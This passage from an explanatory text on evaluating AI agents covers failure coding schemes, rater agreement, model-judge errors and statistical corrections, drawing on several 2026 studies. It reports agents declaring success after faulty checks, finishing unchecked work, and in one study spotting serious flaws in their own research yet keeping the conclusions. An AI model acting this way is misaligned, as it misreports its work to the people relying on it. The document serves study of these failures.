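| Does the next attempt differ? | A different executed action, whatever name the model gives it | No |
| Does the new attempt get further? | A reply from the simulator that shows progress | No |

A reader giving plan 2 a single mark for "self-correction" might say yes because of its text or no because of its actions. With separate questions, two readers are more likely to agree, and their answers show where the recovery failed.

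A language model can draft the categories. In *VisGym*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, since superseded, on 17 kinds of visual task, with 70 attempts per task at each difficulty level. They had GPT-4.1 list the faults in each run and group similar ones. One recurring fault was repeating an illegal action after an error message, such as moving into a wall again after being told of the collision. Another was continuing to use a single operation, such as rotating an object by the same angle every time.

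The researchers then tested how much four of the models depended on such messages. When they removed the text that reported collisions and other illegal moves, leaving only the images, the average performance of all four models fell. So the models were using the messages, even though the same kind of message often failed to stop them in individual runs. A list of faults could not show this, because it leaves out the times a message worked.

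Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) come close to the full procedure in *AGENTRX*. They studied failed runs by agents that handled retail orders, diagnosed faults in cloud services and carried out web and file tasks. Annotators marked every failure in a run, including those the agent recovered from, and then identified the earliest one it did not recover from. The researchers settled on nine categories of failure, such as misreading a tool's output or departing from the plan, and then applied the definitions unchanged to 45 runs from other collections. Each category has a short checklist of yes-or-no questions to settle borderline cases.

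Annotation was slow, taking 20 to 24 minutes per run and 62.5 hours for all 170 runs. Every run had failed, so the results show how failures differ from one another but not whether the same mistakes are less common in successful runs.

### How well readers agree

Raw agreement can be misleading when a behaviour is rare, since two people who almost always answer "no" will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected by chance, given how often each person says yes, then

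κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two readers agree on 90 of 100 runs. If each says yes to half the runs, chance would produce 50% agreement, so κ = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If each says yes to only 10 runs, chance would produce 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so κ = (0.9 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44. In the second case, both readers say yes to only five of the 15 runs that at least one of them said yes to.

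In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 800 runs in which agents carried out scientific research projects from hypothesis to report. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted 100 tasks each. The study used 45 categories of failure, five times as many as Barke and colleagues used. Experts developed the categories, and three of them labelled a sample of 50 runs. Over five rounds they revised the categories and resolved disagreements, and their agreement (κ) reached 0.85.

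*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which two separate panels of three people used 18 draft categories to label 182 failed runs from a wide range of agent benchmarks. Overall agreement was κ = 0.66. Twelve categories reached the researchers' threshold of 0.5, and the researchers dropped the other six from the main results.

| Study | Runs used to measure agreement | Categories | Agreement between people | Performance of the model judge |
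|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | 50 | 45 | κ = 0.85 | κ = 0.75 |
| Barke and colleagues | 30 | 9 | κ = 0.89 | Right category in about 46% to 66% of runs, depending on the setting |
| Shi and colleagues, Harbor | 182 | 18, of which 12 kept | κ = 0.66 | κ = 0.51 on the 12 |

The differences in κ can't be used to rank the schemes, because agreement was measured under different conditions. Fei and colleagues appear to have measured it on the same runs they used to improve the definitions, which makes a high figure easier to reach. Barke and colleagues measured it on runs from the three settings that had shaped their categories, and they give no separate figure for the 45 new runs. The Harbor panels didn't overlap, so the lower Harbor figure is probably a better guide to what a new group of readers would achieve.

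Readers tend to agree more about what they can observe than about what an agent understood. Fei and colleagues found it easier to settle cases in which a failure left visible evidence, such as a program that contradicted the written report. They treat their figures for shallow reasoning and failure to change course as less certain, though they don't report agreement separately for each group of categories.

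*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated safety benchmark of 1,000 generated agent runs, each labelled safe or unsafe. Each unsafe run also has three detailed labels, for the source of the risk, the agent's main mistake and the harm. Five reviewers went through the whole collection and changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels but 165 of the roughly 1,490 detailed labels. About a quarter of the unsafe runs needed at least one change to their detailed labels.

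Models had the same difficulty. GPT-5.4 classified 73.7% of the runs correctly as safe or unsafe, but identified the right kind of mistake, out of 14, in only 13.5% of the unsafe runs. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. Part of the problem may be having to choose one main mistake, since a run can contain several and people may reasonably disagree about which was decisive.

Panels can disagree about a category even when it describes something observable. The category "wrong output location" failed the Harbor test, although a reader can check it by comparing two file names. One panel never used it. That panel also never used "premature termination", defined as announcing an action and stopping before carrying it out. It may have put such cases under "plan over implementation", which has almost the same definition. Overlapping categories like these can lower agreement even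 when nobody disputes what happened.

### What model judges miss and invent

At 20 minutes a run, reading 800 runs would take one person nearly seven weeks full time, so researchers often have a model judge apply the coding scheme. Fei and colleagues found that a judge given only the transcript, in a single request, reached an agreement of 0.53 with the experts, while one that could also open the agent's files and run its code reached 0.75.

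An overall figure can still hide serious errors in individual categories. Barke and colleagues found that missing information from the user was the most common cause of failure in 39 failed retail runs, accounting for a third of them. In their published breakdown, the judge identified none of these cases correctly, even with the checklist and automatically generated evidence. Anyone who relied on the judge's totals would have been wrong about what most needed fixing.

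The Harbor judge was least reliable on several of the categories that matter most for self-correction. Its labels were reliable enough to report separately for only six categories, including syntax errors and missing files. The categories that fell short included finishing without checking the work and declaring success after a faulty check. People had agreed on these reasonably well, but the judge flagged unchecked work only about a tenth as often as it should have.

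Shi and colleagues tried 14 versions of the Harbor judge's instructions and found that small changes could have large effects. The judge's κ for recognizing time-outs was 0.48 with a short definition but zero with a long one that told it to give time-outs priority. A program could have read most time-outs directly from the error log, so a judge is better reserved for cases that need interpretation. The researchers also tuned the instructions on the same 182 runs they used to score the judge, so it may perform worse on new runs.

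Instructions can also make a judge report too many problems. Fei and colleagues told theirs to describe 25 to 40 in each run. The software rejected descriptions with too few and prompted the judge for at least five more. Weak runs had a lower minimum, and the judge did not have to assign every problem to one of the 45 categories. Still, a quota encourages a judge to report doubtful cases.

Their published figures suggest that the quota may have mattered. If the accuracy, precision and recall on the 50 checked runs are simple pooled figures, the judge found about 10 kinds of failure per run there. It found about 16 per run in the full set of 800. The sample may have been unusual, or the researchers may have calculated the figures in another way, but the gap is large enough to justify a second check on runs from the full set.

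This affects the study's most striking result, which closely resembles the earlier examples of agents that describe a loop and stay in it. In 82.5% of runs, according to the judge, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work and left its conclusion unchanged. In one case, an agent wrote that its control experiment gave exactly zero by construction, then kept the contrast with that control as its main finding. Both statements are in the record, so this example is well supported. The overall rate is less certain because the judge's instructions included a specific warning that agents often do this, and because the judge could see which model had produced each run.

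### Correcting the count of a rare behaviour

A judge that is usually right can still give a badly wrong count when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that an agent really corrects itself in 5% of 2,000 runs, or 100 runs. The judge detects 90% of true cases (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (its specificity):

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction happened (100 runs) | 90 | 10 |
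| It did not (1,900 runs) | 95 | 1,805 |

The judge flags 185 runs (9.25%), nearly twice the true rate. More than half of the flagged runs (95 of 185) are false alarms, so an author who picks an example from them has to read it carefully.

If researchers know the judge's sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, they can recover the true rate from the flagged share *f*:

true rate = (*f* + *Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

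Here the correction gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425/0.85 = 5%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Errors of this kind also distort comparisons. If a new model corrects itself in 10% of runs and an old one in 5%, the judge flags 13.5% and 9.25%. The new model then appears to correct itself about one and a half times as often as the old one, when the true ratio is two.

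A worse problem arises if the judge raises more false alarms for one model than for the other, which is likely when one model writes "wait" and "let me check" more often. Suppose both models correct themselves in 5% of runs, but the judge's specificity is 95% for the old model and 90% for the new one. The judge then flags 9.25% of the old model's runs and 14% of the new model's, and false alarms account for the entire difference. Researchers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model, using runs that people have labelled.

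The corrected rate is only as accurate as these measurements. If people label 200 runs without the behaviour and the judge wrongly flags 10 of them, the estimated specificity is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 91% to 97%. With a flagged share of 9.25%, the corrected rate could then range from 0.3% to 7.5%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly. For rare behaviours, it's often better to have people check every flagged run and a random sample of the rest. In the example, they would read the 185 flagged runs to remove false alarms, and use the sample to estimate how many runs with the behaviour the judge missed among the other 1,815.

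### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Once the counts are trustworthy, the two agents should face the same tasks, and for claims about recovery, the same errors. Suppose a new model and a baseline each continue from a faulty state in 300 tasks:

| | Baseline recovers | Baseline does not |
|---|---|---|
| New model recovers | 90 | 40 |
| New model does not | 20 | 150 |

The new model recovers in 130 tasks (43.3%) and the baseline in 110 (36.7%). McNemar's test uses only the 60 tasks on which they differ; the new model recovers in 40 of these and the baseline in 20. If the models were equally good, each of the 60 tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 1.3%. This is fairly strong evidence of a difference, provided that the researchers didn't choose the tasks after seeing the results.

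The size of the difference matters as well. If *b* and *c* are the two counts of differing tasks and *n* is the total, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*.

This gives a difference of 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 11.7. Treating the results as coming from two unrelated sets of tasks would widen the interval to between −1.2 and 14.5 points, which would no longer rule out equal performance. Pairing the results by task narrows the interval because it removes the variation between easy and hard tasks.

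The *SpaceAct* experiments include real comparisons of this kind. Shi and colleagues reran models on the same tasks with extra information or with some of it removed, and counted how many pairs of runs improved or got worse:

| Change | Models | Average score | Pairs that improved | Pairs that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a correct high-level plan | 3 strongest | 65.1 → 80.3 | 10 | 8 |
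| Adding the plan and exact positions | 3 strongest | 65.1 → 96.6 | 18 | 0 |
| Removing the picture of the contact point | 7 | 31.8 → 30.3 | 9 | 20 |

A plan raised the average score by 15 points, but only 10 pairs improved while 8 got worse. The average rose because the gains were larger than the losses. By the coin-toss calculation, that split is no evidence that a plan helps on a typical task. Removing the picture of the contact point hardly changed the average, but the pairs split 20 to 9, which would happen by chance only about 6% of the time. Collisions also rose from 14.6 to 23.2 per run. The models evidently made some use of the picture, even though they often collided again after seeing it.

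These calculations overstate the evidence because they treat each pair as independent. The 22 pairs for the strongest models come from only eight tasks, and a plan that happens to suit one task may help all three models on it. Counting tasks instead of pairs is more cautious. For the plan with exact positions, the published numbers imply that at least six of the eight tasks improved and none got worse. The chance of six out of six going the same way is about 3%, compared with less than one in 100,000 for 18 out of 18.

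A plan raised the average score of four weaker models from 10.9 to 35.3 over 32 model-task pairs. About 90% of the gain came from two of the eight tasks, a maze and a set of gears, where all four models reached a perfect score with a plan. The other six tasks gained about 3 points per pair. A different set of eight tasks without a maze or gears might have shown almost no benefit.

Steps within a run are even less independent than runs of the same task. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with 50 steps each, and 20% of its 5,000 steps are repeated actions. Treating every step as an independent observation gives a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. But if 20 of the runs consist entirely of repeated actions and the other 80 have none, there are only 100 independent observations, and the margin is about 7.8 points. Most agents fall between these extremes.

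A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks gives a suitable interval without assuming how closely the steps are related. With 100 tasks, a program draws 100 at random, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the runs and steps from each. It recalculates the difference between the models, repeats the procedure several thousand times and reports the range of the middle 95% of the results. If one task supplies a large share of the errors, as the hidden wire caused about a tenth of Qwen 3.8 Max's collisions, it will be missing from some draws and appear several times in others, which widens the interval.
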